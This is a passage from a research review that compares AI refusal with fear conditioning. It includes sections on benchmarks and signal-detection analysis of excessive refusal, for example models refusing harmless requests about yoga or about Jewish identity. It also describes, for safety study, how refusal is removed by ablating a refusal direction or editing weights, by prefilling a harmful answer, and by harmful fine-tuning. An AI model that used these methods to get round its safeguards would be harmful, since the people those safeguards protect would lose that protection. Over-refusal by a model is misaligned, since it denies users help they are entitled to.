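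The curvature results are harder to interpret. In one part of the final layer, the curvature for refusal rose by a factor of 11.2 after benign fine-tuning, compared with 1.2 for answering science questions. The researchers estimated curvature from how much training on a standard refusal would change the model's weights. That change grows when a model stops giving refusals, so some of the increase may only reflect the loss of refusal, not explain it.

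Refusal was easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced compliance from 85.7% to 34.85% in the model with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.12% in the model with 10,000. Guo and colleagues conclude that the models could still recognise harmful requests, but that fine-tuning had disrupted the link between recognising them and refusing.

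This is evidence that refusal survives suppression, so it fits the fear comparison better than the relapse comparison. A few examples bring refusal back, as in rapid reacquisition. However, the study does not report how many examples a model with no earlier safety training would need. Without that control, recovery after ten examples could reflect memory or just how easy refusal is to learn. The relapse comparison would require harmful compliance to survive safety training. The logit lens results hint at this, since even before benign fine-tuning the model had a compliance signal that refusal overtook only in the late layers.

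Fine-tuning on harmful data seems to change the internal signals more. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) trained a Llama model of the same type on ten harmful examples, and the directions associated with refusal shifted steadily as harmful compliance rose. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning turned the directions associated with harmfulness by an average of 54.4 degrees, where 90 degrees would mean no similarity to the original.

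### Safety in the first few tokens

The effect of the "I'm sorry" opening is weak evidence that safety training survived. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave similar openings to pretrained models with no safety training. Starting the response with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% in a Llama model and from 85.4% to 1.0% in a Gemma model. Models learn in pretraining that text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one.

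The same researchers also measured where in an answer safety training has its effect. At each token of a set of harmful answers, they compared the next-token probabilities of a safety-trained model and its pretrained original. The two models differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer for safety-trained models to continue, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changed the probabilities of the first few tokens most. Six steps of this fine-tuning raised one model's rate of harmful compliance from 1.5% to 87.9%.

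This supports the relapse comparison, because safety fine-tuning seems to leave the pretrained model's way of continuing a harmful answer largely intact after the opening. Qi and colleagues' explanation resembles protection from extinction, with the refusal as the safety signal. A model that always opens with a refusal never reaches a harmful answer during reinforcement learning, so training has almost nothing to penalise.

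Later work suggests that safety training can reach further into an answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed harmful tokens about three times as strongly in total as a standard method, and still 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100. Models may also keep representing harm after they begin to comply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting, partway through an answer, the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. As the answer went on, activations at these markers distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly.

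### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a way to switch off refusal without any training. In each of 13 open chat models, they averaged the activations for 128 harmful requests, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. They repeated this at different layers and token positions and kept the direction that controlled refusal best. To remove it, they subtracted the part of the activations that lay along it:

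*x*′ = *x* − *r*(*r* · *x*)

Here *x* is the list of activations and *r* is the direction, scaled to length 1. If *x* is (3, 4) and *r* is (1, 0), removing *r* from *x* leaves (0, 4). Removing the direction at every layer nearly eliminated refusal of harmful requests. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

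The procedure uses no examples of harmful answers, so it cannot have taught the models to comply. Their compliance afterwards is therefore good evidence that safety training had suppressed harmful compliance without removing it. That compliance could have come from pretraining or from general training to follow instructions.

Removing the direction did not always remove refusal. Arditi and colleagues also removed the direction permanently by editing the weights. One Llama-2 model edited this way gave harmful answers to 22.6% of requests with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, and to 79.9% without it.

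*Minionese* (2026) describes later work that found a more complicated structure. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. A prompt designed to get round safety training can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated directions for 11 sets of refusals. The similarity between them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Strengthening any of them nevertheless had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Removing the direction for safety refusals left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% for other types of request, such as those that were incomplete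 or beyond the model's abilities.

A model can keep its refusal direction and still be unsafe. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared two ways of protecting a Mistral model during fine-tuning. When they trained it to match the original model's outputs, the direction hardly moved (similarity 0.976), but the model complied with 46.7% of harmful requests. The original had complied with 52.1%, so this method mostly preserved a weak level of safety. When they had the model rehearse refusals instead, the direction moved much further (0.718) and compliance fell to 1.0%. In a Llama model that rehearsed refusals, removing the model's own refusal direction eliminated only 6% of its refusals, so refusal had evidently come to depend on something else.

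An old direction can also remain effective after fine-tuning. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports an experiment on a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on medical data. Adding the original model's refusal direction back in reduced the success rate of one type of attack from 31% to 4%. This does not show that the fine-tuned model still produced that direction itself.

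### Neurons that mask unlearned facts

*Erase or Hide?* bases its evidence for masking neurons on each neuron's influence on a forgotten answer. It estimates this influence by multiplying the neuron's activation by the effect that a small increase in activation would have on the answer's probability. An activation of 2 with an effect of 0.1 gives an influence of 0.2, and an effect of −0.1 gives −0.2. If unlearning erased a fact, the positive influences should shrink. With most methods, the negative influences instead grew by more than the positive ones shrank.

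They then retrained a Llama model with three billion weights on a tenth of the facts it had unlearned. Accuracy on the remaining facts rose from 0% to 68% after one unlearning method and to 18% after another. It started at 0% because the test included only questions that the model had answered wrongly. Each question had three options, so guessing alone could raise accuracy to 33%. Accuracy exceeded this level after four of the six standard methods, which suggests that the facts had survived. Retraining on benign data instead did not raise the Llama model's accuracy above the level expected from guessing after any of the six methods, but it raised a Qwen model's accuracy to 64% after one of them.

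A score below chance can also reveal hidden knowledge. The researchers used the logit lens to see whether each layer favoured the right answer or a random wrong one. After one unlearning method, some later layers favoured the right answer only about 20% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from layers with no information. The network must still have contained information about the right answer to score so far below chance.

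### Dormant safety in reasoning models

Li, Si and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* that safety can survive similarly in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. One such model, a seven-billion-weight Qwen from the DeepSeek-R1 series, gave harmful answers to 45% of the requests in one benchmark. Adding a few demonstrations of refusal to the prompt reduced this to 23%. Disabling the units most important for reasoning also made the model safer, while disabling a random 20% of units did not.

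The researchers then trained the model to imitate the activations of its own pruned version on harmful requests. Harmful answers fell from 45% to 1%, while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell only from 92% to 91%. The same method reduced harmful answers from 66% to 6% in a medical model and from 47% to 3% in a financial one. The models tested for excessive refusal still refused fewer than 5% of harmless requests.

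Li and colleagues conclude that training in reasoning masks an older safety mechanism. However, when they chose which units to disable, they spared those that were important for a set of safety examples from AdvBench, one of the two benchmarks on which they tested the pruned models. The random pruning did not deliberately spare these units, so it was not a fair control.

The researchers say the R1 models were not built from safety-trained models, but OpenThinker-7B, another model in the study, was. Their method worked about as well on both, reducing OpenThinker-7B's harmful answers from 43% to 0%. If recovery does not require earlier safety training, it cannot show that such training survived. The models may have learned enough about refusal from other data.

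*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports probe results consistent with masking. In poorly aligned reasoning models, a refusal probe gave scores similar to those in well-aligned models for much of the reasoning, but the scores dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer.

### What would count as a competing memory

A probe meant to detect a tendency to refuse may instead detect the subject or wording of a request. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in both, and a model can learn to represent both from pretraining alone. The probe might therefore give high scores in a model that never learned to refuse. Researchers could check for this by running the same procedure on the original pretrained model, or by comparing equally harmful requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers.

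To show that a competing memory exists, researchers would have to identify two components that push behaviour in opposite directions and can each be damaged without damaging the other. Haubrich and colleagues came close to this in rats with a drug that weakened whichever memory was dominant. Removing the refusal direction from a language model is half of the equivalent experiment, because it disables refusal and the model then complies with harmful requests.

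The other half would be to remove whatever supports harmful compliance while leaving refusal and ordinary helpfulness intact. This may be impossible if harmful compliance has no components of its own and is just general helpfulness applied to a harmful request. Refusal would then be an exception that safety training adds to a general habit of helping, and a model could lose it without recovering a separate harmful memory.

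## Experiments on fear that spreads too widely in anxiety disorders

Clinical fears often spread beyond the thing that caused them. A person who has a panic attack in one shopping mall may come to fear every mall, or may avoid climbing stairs because exercise makes the heart race as it did during the attack. Psychologists call this generalisation. Some generalisation is useful, because a danger rarely looks exactly the same twice. If a language model's refusals are compared to fear, too much generalisation corresponds to refusing harmless requests.

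### Measuring how far fear spreads

Lissek, Rabin and colleagues (2010) measured the spread of fear in 19 patients with panic disorder and 19 healthy people. During conditioning, participants saw a large ring and a small ring on a screen. One was the threat ring, which ended in a shock to the wrist on nine of its 12 presentations, and the other was the safe ring, which never did. The large ring was the threat for half of the participants. The researchers then added rings of eight sizes in between, all without shocks. They continued to give a shock on half of the threat ring's presentations, because the fear might otherwise have been extinguished during the test.

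The researchers measured participants' startle blinks and asked them to rate the risk of shock from 1 to 3. Plotting these responses against ring size gives a generalisation gradient. The flatter the gradient, the more widely fear spreads to rings unlike the threat ring.

Both groups learned to fear the threat ring about equally well, judging by their startle. The difference appeared in the intermediate rings, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. The table shows how much more each ring startled people than the safe ring did, as an effect size (*d*) in units of standard deviation:

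| Ring | Panic patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Threat ring | 1.14 | 1.27 |
| Pair nearest the threat ring | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Second pair | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Third pair | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Pair nearest the safe ring | 0.37 | 0.20 |

In healthy people, only the pair nearest the threat ring startled them significantly more than the safe ring. In patients, three of the four pairs did, although the third only just reached significance. The two groups' curves also differed in shape (*p* = 0.03), which is moderate evidence from 38 people.

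Lissek, Kaczkurkin and colleagues (2014), in *Generalized Anxiety Disorder Is Associated With Overgeneralization of Classically Conditioned Fear*, repeated the experiment with 22 patients and 26 healthy people. Startle in the healthy group fell sharply between the threat ring and the rings most like it, but in patients it hardly fell. Both studies found flatter curves in patients, though the panic patients had differed from healthy people further along the gradient. The generalised anxiety result is also less secure, because ten of the patients had social anxiety disorder as well. Without them the group difference in startle was no longer significant, though the remaining 12 showed a similar pattern. An earlier experiment on generalised anxiety had found no unusual spread of fear in either behaviour or pupil size.

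### Combined results and larger samples

*A meta-analysis of conditioned fear generalization in anxiety-related disorders* (2022) combined 16 studies, with 439 participants who had an anxiety-related disorder or similar, milder symptoms and 428 comparison participants. Fear spread significantly further in the first group, but the difference was small: 0.24 standard deviations for the straight-line trend of the gradient and 0.30 for its curvature, which only nine studies reported. A separate meta-analysis of 11 studies, by Fraunfelter and colleagues, found a difference in curvature of 0.44. If individual scores are normally distributed, a difference of 0.30 means a randomly chosen patient will have a flatter curve than a randomly chosen healthy person about 58% of the time.

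The results vary significantly between studies, and the 2022 meta-analysis could not trace the variation to the type of disorder, the sample or the method. With only 16 studies, it could easily have missed a real cause. Publication bias may also have inflated the average, since journals are more likely to publish a small study if its effect is large. In the panic study, the difference in curvature was 0.71, more than twice the combined figure. The meta-analysis included two unpublished datasets, which would reduce this bias but not remove it.

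Patients also respond more strongly than healthy people to the safe cue, as Duits and colleagues (2015) found in a meta-analysis of conditioning experiments. In the panic study, patients rated the risk of the safe ring at 1.60 on average during conditioning, against 1.15 for healthy people, yet they rated the threat ring slightly lower (2.50 against 2.72). Fear may have spread all the way from the threat ring to the safe one, or patients may be slow to learn what is safe. Patients may also be more tense in general, which would fit the 2025 meta-analysis that Steggles and colleagues describe.

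General tension raises fear of every cue without flattening the gradient. Reinhard, Mittermeier and colleagues (2023), in *Fear conditioning and fear generalization in children and adolescents with anxiety disorders*, found this pattern in 39 patients and 40 healthy participants aged 10 to 17. Participants saw two women's faces, only one of which was paired with a scream, and computer-made blends of the two as intermediate cues. Patients gave more fearful ratings to every face, but the curves had the same shape in both groups. Nearly half of the patients had social anxiety disorder, so the faces themselves may have made them tense. *Fear Generalization in Adolescent Anxiety Disorders* (2026) cites this result as a reason to doubt that anxious people of all ages overgeneralise.

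In adults, the result can depend on how fear is measured. Neueder, Andreatta and Pauli (2019), in *Contextual Fear Conditioning and Fear Generalization in Individuals With Panic Attacks*, studied the spread of fear between virtual environments in 21 people who had panic attacks and 22 who did not. Fear spread further in the group with panic attacks according to their ratings, but not their bodily reactions. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Overgeneralization of conditioned fear in patients with social anxiety disorder*, report a wider spread in 26 adult patients. Their experiment used faces as cues and contemptuous comments as part of the outcome.

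The largest recent samples consist of healthy people. Stegmann, Reutter and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Considerations in Assessing Fear Generalization as a Predictor of Anxiety*, tested whether more anxious people have flatter gradients, using data from 1,175 people in one sample and 256 in another. They compared several ways of scoring a gradient, including the linear deviation score, which is the average response to the threat and safe cues minus the average response to the cues in between. For responses of 10 to the threat cue, 2 to the safe cue and an average of 4 to the others, the score is 6 − 4 = 2. A score near zero means that responses fall in a straight line from the threat cue to the safe cue, which indicates a wider spread of fear. But the score also halves if all the differences between a person's responses halve, so people who react less to everything can appear to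 generalise more.

None of the scores was related to anxious traits in either sample. The scores were only moderately reliable when based on ratings and unreliable when based on skin conductance, and low reliability weakens any observed correlation. However, low reliability probably doesn't explain the result for ratings. If the true correlation were 0.3, with a reliability of 0.5 for the gradient and 0.9 for the anxiety questionnaire, the observed correlation would be about 0.2, which would be easy to detect in a sample of 1,175.

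The finding counts against the idea that, across the whole population, fear spreads steadily further as anxiety increases, though it does not contradict the studies of patients. However, Reinhard and colleagues cite a study of healthy adults in which a wider spread predicted anxiety six months later. Most comparisons with patients measure the spread of fear and anxiety disorders at the same time, so they cannot show whether overgeneralisation causes the disorders or results from them. *Dynamics of Fear‐Generalization Processes and Their Predictive Value* (2026) sets out a plan to follow adolescents and adults over time to find out.

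### Three causes of a flat gradient

The simplest cause is a failure to tell the cues apart. In the study of generalised anxiety, healthy people took longer to rate the rings closest in size to the threat ring than the threat ring itself, as people do when they are unsure. Patients took about the same time to rate both. They may not have noticed the difference in size, or may have noticed it and thought it unimportant. Asking people to judge whether two rings are the same size, with no shocks involved, would help separate these possibilities. *Reduced autobiographical memory specificity is associated with impaired discrimination learning* links poor discrimination in anxious patients with vague memories of their own lives. Its task had no unpleasant outcome, so the difficulty may extend beyond fear.

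People can also see the difference clearly and respond anyway, because they have a lower threshold. Dunsmoor and Paz (2015) point out that missing a real danger costs more than a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability that a cue is dangerous, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Responding is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

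The threshold is 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Two people with these different thresholds would behave differently when both think that a ring has a 5% chance of bringing a shock, even though they see the ring equally well. This account correctly predicts that fear spreads further after strong shocks than after weak ones.

The third cause is inference from a category or a meaning. *Spreading the reduction of fear* (Wong, 2025) describes work by Dunsmoor and Murphy on typical members of a category, such as cows among mammals, and atypical ones, such as bats. People become more afraid of new members of a category when shocks accompany typical members than when shocks accompany atypical ones. They seem to infer from a typical example that the whole category is dangerous, but they treat an atypical one as a special case.

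Inference can even make people fear a harmless cue more than the one that came before the shock. In experiments that Wong reviews, a green cue was safe and a blue-green one was sometimes followed by a shock. Some participants concluded that bluer colours were more dangerous, and they most feared the bluest cue, which had never been followed by a shock. Confusing it with the blue-green cue would not explain why they feared it more. Fear can also spread between things that look nothing alike if people have learned to link them symbolically. Boldrin, Quigley and Dymond (2025) review such cases in *Symbolic or derived generalization of fear and avoidance in humans*.

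All three causes could also make a language model refuse harmless requests, and a flat gradient would not show which one was responsible.

### Why extinction spreads less than fear

Wong's review of 39 experiments suggests that extinction does not spread as easily as fear. Extinction with the original cue usually reduces fear of similar cues, but extinction with a similar cue tends to leave people afraid of the original and of other similar cues. A therapist may therefore be unable to treat a fear of dogs with just any dog. This is a problem for exposure therapy because therapists can rarely use the original cue, which may be, for example, a person who abused the patient in childhood.

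One explanation treats each cue as a set of features that gain and lose strength separately. Suppose the original cue has four features, each with a strength of 0.25, so the total fear is 1. A similar cue shares two of these features and has two neutral ones of its own, so it produces half as much fear. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, extinction with the original cue reduces the strength of all four features to zero, so the similar cue then produces no fear either.

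Extinction with the similar cue works less well. If its four features are equally salient, each loses 0.125. The two shared features fall to 0.125 and the two neutral ones to −0.125, so the similar cue no longer produces fear. But the original cue still produces fear of 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. A different similar cue that shares only the other two features with the original produces as much fear as before.

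The example also predicts that several similar cues will work better than one, but not as well as the original. Extinction with a second similar cue that has the other two original features would reduce fear of the original to 0.5. This fits an experiment by Zbozinek and Craske in which extinction with nine similar cues left more fear than extinction with the original. In experiments by Waters and colleagues, extinction with both the original and similar cues left people less afraid of new similar cues, but more afraid of the original, than extinction with the original alone.

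How far extinction spreads also depends on which substitute is used for the original cue. Struyf and colleagues used a series of increasingly fearful faces and paired one from the middle of the series with shock. Extinction with the most fearful face spread about as well as extinction with the original, and better than with a less fearful one. Participants had expected a shock after the most fearful face about as strongly as after the original, so they had more to learn when no shock came. In another experiment, extinction spread further when researchers told participants that the cue was typical of its category, as had been found for fear.

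Larger surprises do not always reduce fear more, however. When Scheveneels and colleagues presented cues in random order rather than from least to most frightening, participants expected shock more strongly throughout extinction but were no less afraid afterwards.

Extinction with the original cue can also leave people afraid of similar cues, as it did in five of the studies that Wong reviews. Four of the five tested people on a later day, so spontaneous recovery may be the reason. Anxiety also seems to matter. Klein and colleagues tested 28 anxious children and adolescents and 33 others seven to ten days after extinction, and the anxious group judged a wider range of cues to be threatening.

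The feature account and the threshold account make opposite predictions about people whose fear spreads widely. If their fear spreads because the original cue and a similar one share many features, extinction with the similar cue should also readily reduce fear of the original. If it spreads because they are cautious, they should be reluctant to conclude that the original is safe just because a similar cue was. An experiment could test this by measuring each person's generalisation gradient before running extinction with a similar cue.

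### How avoidance keeps fear alive

Someone who avoids every shopping mall never learns that most visits end without a panic attack. A patient who does go, but leaves at the first sign of anxiety, may not learn this either. If no attack follows, the patient attributes this to leaving, and the mall seems as dangerous as before. This is protection from extinction, with the patient's own action as the safety signal. Generalisation makes the problem worse because the patient fears more places, and may avoid each of them and never learn that it is safe.

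The protective action can be mental. In an experiment by Hennings and colleagues, which Wong reviews, participants first received shocks after pictures of both animals and tools. During extinction, they tried to suppress mental images of one category. The next day, they expected shocks more after new pictures from that category than after new pictures from the other. The researchers suggest that participants had attributed the absence of shocks to their efforts to suppress the images.

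Preventing avoidance during extinction does not necessarily stop people from avoiding later. Klein and colleagues taught 34 young people and 45 adults an action that stopped an unpleasant outcome, then made the action unavailable during extinction. When it became available again, participants still used it in response to similar cues. Reinforcement learning could create a related problem for a language model, because a model that always refuses a harmless request cannot receive a reward for answering it.

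### Training people to tell cues apart

In discrimination training, people practise telling a dangerous cue from harmless ones that resemble it. *Training discrimination diminishes maladaptive avoidance of innocuous stimuli* reports that the training reduced avoidance of harmless cues in a conditioning experiment. Herzog, Andreatta and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Generalization of Conditioned Fear*, found that it helped to give feedback and to use training material related to the fear. Success in the laboratory is only indirect evidence that the training would help patients, whose fear may spread for different reasons.

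Training people to tell cues apart should help most when they confuse the cues. It could also help people with a low threshold, if it makes them certain enough that a cue is safe. For example, someone who reacts to any risk above 5% will stop reacting to a harmless ring once training has lowered their estimate of its risk from 20% to 2%. The training would probably do less for someone who fears a whole category, since they can already tell its members apart and need evidence that most of them are safe.

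## Benchmarks and deployment data on excessive refusal

Someone who asks a chatbot how to kill a Python process wants to stop a frozen program. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives this as an example of a harmless request that a safety-trained model may refuse because it contains the words "how to kill a python". In the fear comparison, such requests correspond to the rings that looked like the threat ring but were never followed by a shock.

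### How researchers measure excessive refusal

The first widely used test of excessive refusal was XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023. It has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and 200 harmful prompts, which are needed because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones. In 2024 Justin Cui and colleagues released OR-Bench, a set of about 80,000 borderline prompts written by language models. Many researchers use only its hardest thousand or so, called Hard-1K, and refusal rates on that subset are far higher than a typical user would see.

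The simplest way to score the answers is to search them for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". According to *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026), this undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models by an amount that depends on each model's style. Most recent studies use another language model as the judge. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) used two judges from different model families, which agreed closely on excessive refusal but much less on harmful compliance.

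### Refusal rates in 2026

Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 models whose weights are public. Five of their results on OR-Bench show how widely the models differ:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

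The two rates were almost uncorrelated across all 21 models (−0.03). Measured refusal rates also depend on the benchmark, since Llama-3-8B refused only 4.22% of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

Commercial models refuse much less often, at least in their developers' own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results for requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas. Anthropic ran each test once without a system prompt and once with the prompt that the model receives on the claude.ai website:

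| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, no system prompt | The same, claude.ai prompt | Harmless requests refused, no system prompt | The same, claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

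These harmless requests are about sensitive subjects but, unlike those in XSTest, are not necessarily written to look harmful. The tests also leave out the classifiers, separate programs that block some requests before the user gets an answer, so the figures describe the model rather than the whole product.

Less data is available for a comparison with current GPT and Gemini models. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 13 models in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To save money, they gave these three only 28 to 30 XSTest prompts each, while the other ten models received 850 prompts from two benchmarks. Only about 20 of the XSTest prompts were harmless, so each harmless prompt that a model always refuses adds about five percentage points to its false refusal rate. All three models distinguished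 harmful from harmless prompts well, but the sample is too small to rank them.

### Separating caution from confusion

A model may refuse a harmless request because it refuses at the slightest sign of danger, or because it cannot tell the request from a harmful one. Signal detection theory separates these two causes.

The theory assumes that every request produces some amount of apparent danger, and that the model refuses when this amount exceeds a threshold. Harmful requests produce more on average, but the two groups overlap. If both follow bell curves of the same width, two measures describe the model's behaviour:

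sensitivity = *z*(refusal rate for harmful requests) − *z*(refusal rate for harmless requests)

criterion = −½ × [*z*(refusal rate for harmful requests) + *z*(refusal rate for harmless requests)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, so a higher value means the model discriminates better. The criterion is the position of the threshold, and a lower value means the model refuses more readily.

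Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. After more safety training, it refuses 99.5% and 20%. The last row of the table shows what would have happened if the model had become more cautious without losing any sensitivity:

| | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 98% | 3% | 3.93 | −0.09 |
| After | 99.5% | 20% | 3.42 | −0.87 |
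| More caution only | 99.5% | 8.7% | 3.93 | −0.61 |

The retrained model refuses more harmful requests than before, but it is worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Greater caution alone would have raised its refusal rate on harmless requests from 3% to 8.7%. The rest of the increase, to 20%, comes from confusing the two kinds of request.

These measures correspond to two of the causes of a flat gradient in human fear. People with a low threshold for fear have a low criterion, and people who cannot tell two cues apart have low sensitivity. Fear of a whole category would also appear as low sensitivity if the test included both dangerous and harmless members of that category.

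Gupta and Tanwisuth measured how system prompts affect criterion and sensitivity. They wrote 72 prompts that stressed different priorities, such as answering, refusing or asking for clarification. The average criterion was 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering and 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing, and it was higher with the answering prompts in all 13 models. Sensitivity changed much less. More explicit instructions also lowered the criterion, from 0.51 to 0.36, without significantly changing sensitivity. Sensitivity varied far more between models than between prompts, ranging from 0.98 to 3.02 among the ten models that received the full test.

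The absolute values are less certain than the comparisons. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted only outright refusals, so a model that answered a harmful request with a safe alternative was scored as failing to refuse. Their automated judge's ratings matched a human rater's on only 69% of 105 answers, and most of the disagreements involved safe alternatives.

In Anthropic's figures, the claude.ai system prompt similarly made Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 more cautious but had little effect on how well they distinguished harmful requests from benign ones. If every safe response to a harmful request counts as a refusal, the prompt changed sensitivity from 4.9 to 4.8 for Opus 5 and from 4.4 to 4.6 for Sonnet 5.

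A new model generation can change sensitivity, the criterion, or both. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether AI agents know when not to act. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, sensitivity hardly changed (1.27 to 1.32), while the criterion moved towards acting (0.49 to 0.76). Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, sensitivity rose from 1.37 to 1.78 and the criterion also moved towards acting. On coding tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones, as one would expect if the criterion had moved towards refusing.

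The near-zero correlation in Al Hasan and Biswas's results suggests that their 21 models differ in more than caution. If all the models were equally able to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, those that refused more harmless prompts should also have given fewer harmful answers. Airavata did worse than Qwen on both counts, which a difference in caution cannot explain. However, several models gave almost no harmful answers, which would keep the correlation low in any case.

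### What training data does to refusal

The amount of safety training was the first cause of excessive refusal that researchers tested experimentally. In 2023 Federico Bianchi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models on a general set of instructions mixed with different numbers of safety examples. A few hundred examples, about 3% of the data, made the models much safer. With too many, they began to refuse harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

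In *UpSafe°C* (2025), ordinary supervised safety training also raised a model's rate of full refusal, from 26.2% to 39.9% on OR-Bench's Hard-1K and from 2.9% to 12.2% on MORBench, another set of borderline prompts.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) looks for the parts of the training data that cause excessive refusal. A harmful request also contains harmless parts, such as the phrase "Can you help me" or a mention of making a video. Because the training answer is a refusal, the model may learn to associate refusal with the harmless parts too. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, every feature present on a trial gains some associative strength.

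To test this, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. They then rewrote the harmless versions in three steps, each less similar to the original. The table shows how often a Llama-3 model refused them. The model had little tendency to refuse anything at the start, and in the last column the harmless examples counted four times as much as the refusals in training:

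| Version of the request | Before safety training | Trained on refusals only | Trained on refusals and harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Some details removed | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Only the general aim left | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

This is a generalisation gradient for refusal. It is almost flat when training includes only refusals and steeper when training also includes harmless examples. The comparison with fear learning predicts this steepening, but most strongly for harmless examples that closely resemble the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues scored refusals by keyword, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the differences are large.

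### When ordinary fine-tuning increases refusal

Fine-tuning with no safety data can also make a model refuse more. *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) reports results for a four-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on WikiQA, a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia. The model's refusal rate rose from 2.8% to 15.6% on harmless XSTest prompts and from 97% to 100% on harmful prompts from another benchmark.

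Fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety made the model more likely to refuse but hardly changed its sensitivity. Because *z* is infinite at exactly 100%, researchers usually add half a refusal to the count and one prompt to the total. With this correction, and assuming 200 harmful prompts, sensitivity was about 3.7 before fine-tuning and 3.8 after. The criterion fell from about 0 to −0.9.

This case was unusual. Refusal of harmless prompts fell in four of the six combinations of model and task for which Abro and Tahir report safety results. In all three Llama cases, refusal of harmful prompts fell too. Fine-tuning on Winogrande, a test of common sense, lowered one model's refusal of harmful prompts from 88% to 75.5% and of harmless prompts from 8% to 3.6%. Its sensitivity again barely changed, from about 2.6 to 2.5. Extinction of refusal would explain a fall in both rates, but not the rise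 in the Qwen model.

Abro and Tahir attribute the unwanted changes to small, random weight adjustments that accumulate during training. They compared the weights before and after fine-tuning, kept the large, structured part of the difference and removed the rest. The Qwen model then refused 4.0% of harmless prompts and 97% of harmful ones, close to its original behaviour. The repair used no safety data, so the new task probably did not require whatever made the model more cautious.

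### Words, topics and intentions

The human experiments varied the size of a ring, whereas requests can resemble each other in wording, topic or apparent intention. The Python process example suggests that models react to single words. In the model Xue and colleagues tested, however, refusal depended more on what a request was about than on its exact words. Rewording a request while keeping its content lowered refusal by less than one percentage point, and refusal fell substantially only when the people, objects and actions in the request were removed.

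Al Hasan and Biswas found a similar effect of topic. On prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about demographic groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of all harmless prompts but 16.3% of those about Jewish people. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to a user who wrote only that they were proud to be Jewish. These refusals resemble overgeneralised fear, in which a person fears every member of a category because one member was dangerous.

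The form of a request can also suggest bad intentions. People who try to get round safety training often ask a model to play a role or treat a question as hypothetical. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models that refuse harmless requests written this way, so the models are responding to an unreliable sign of intent.

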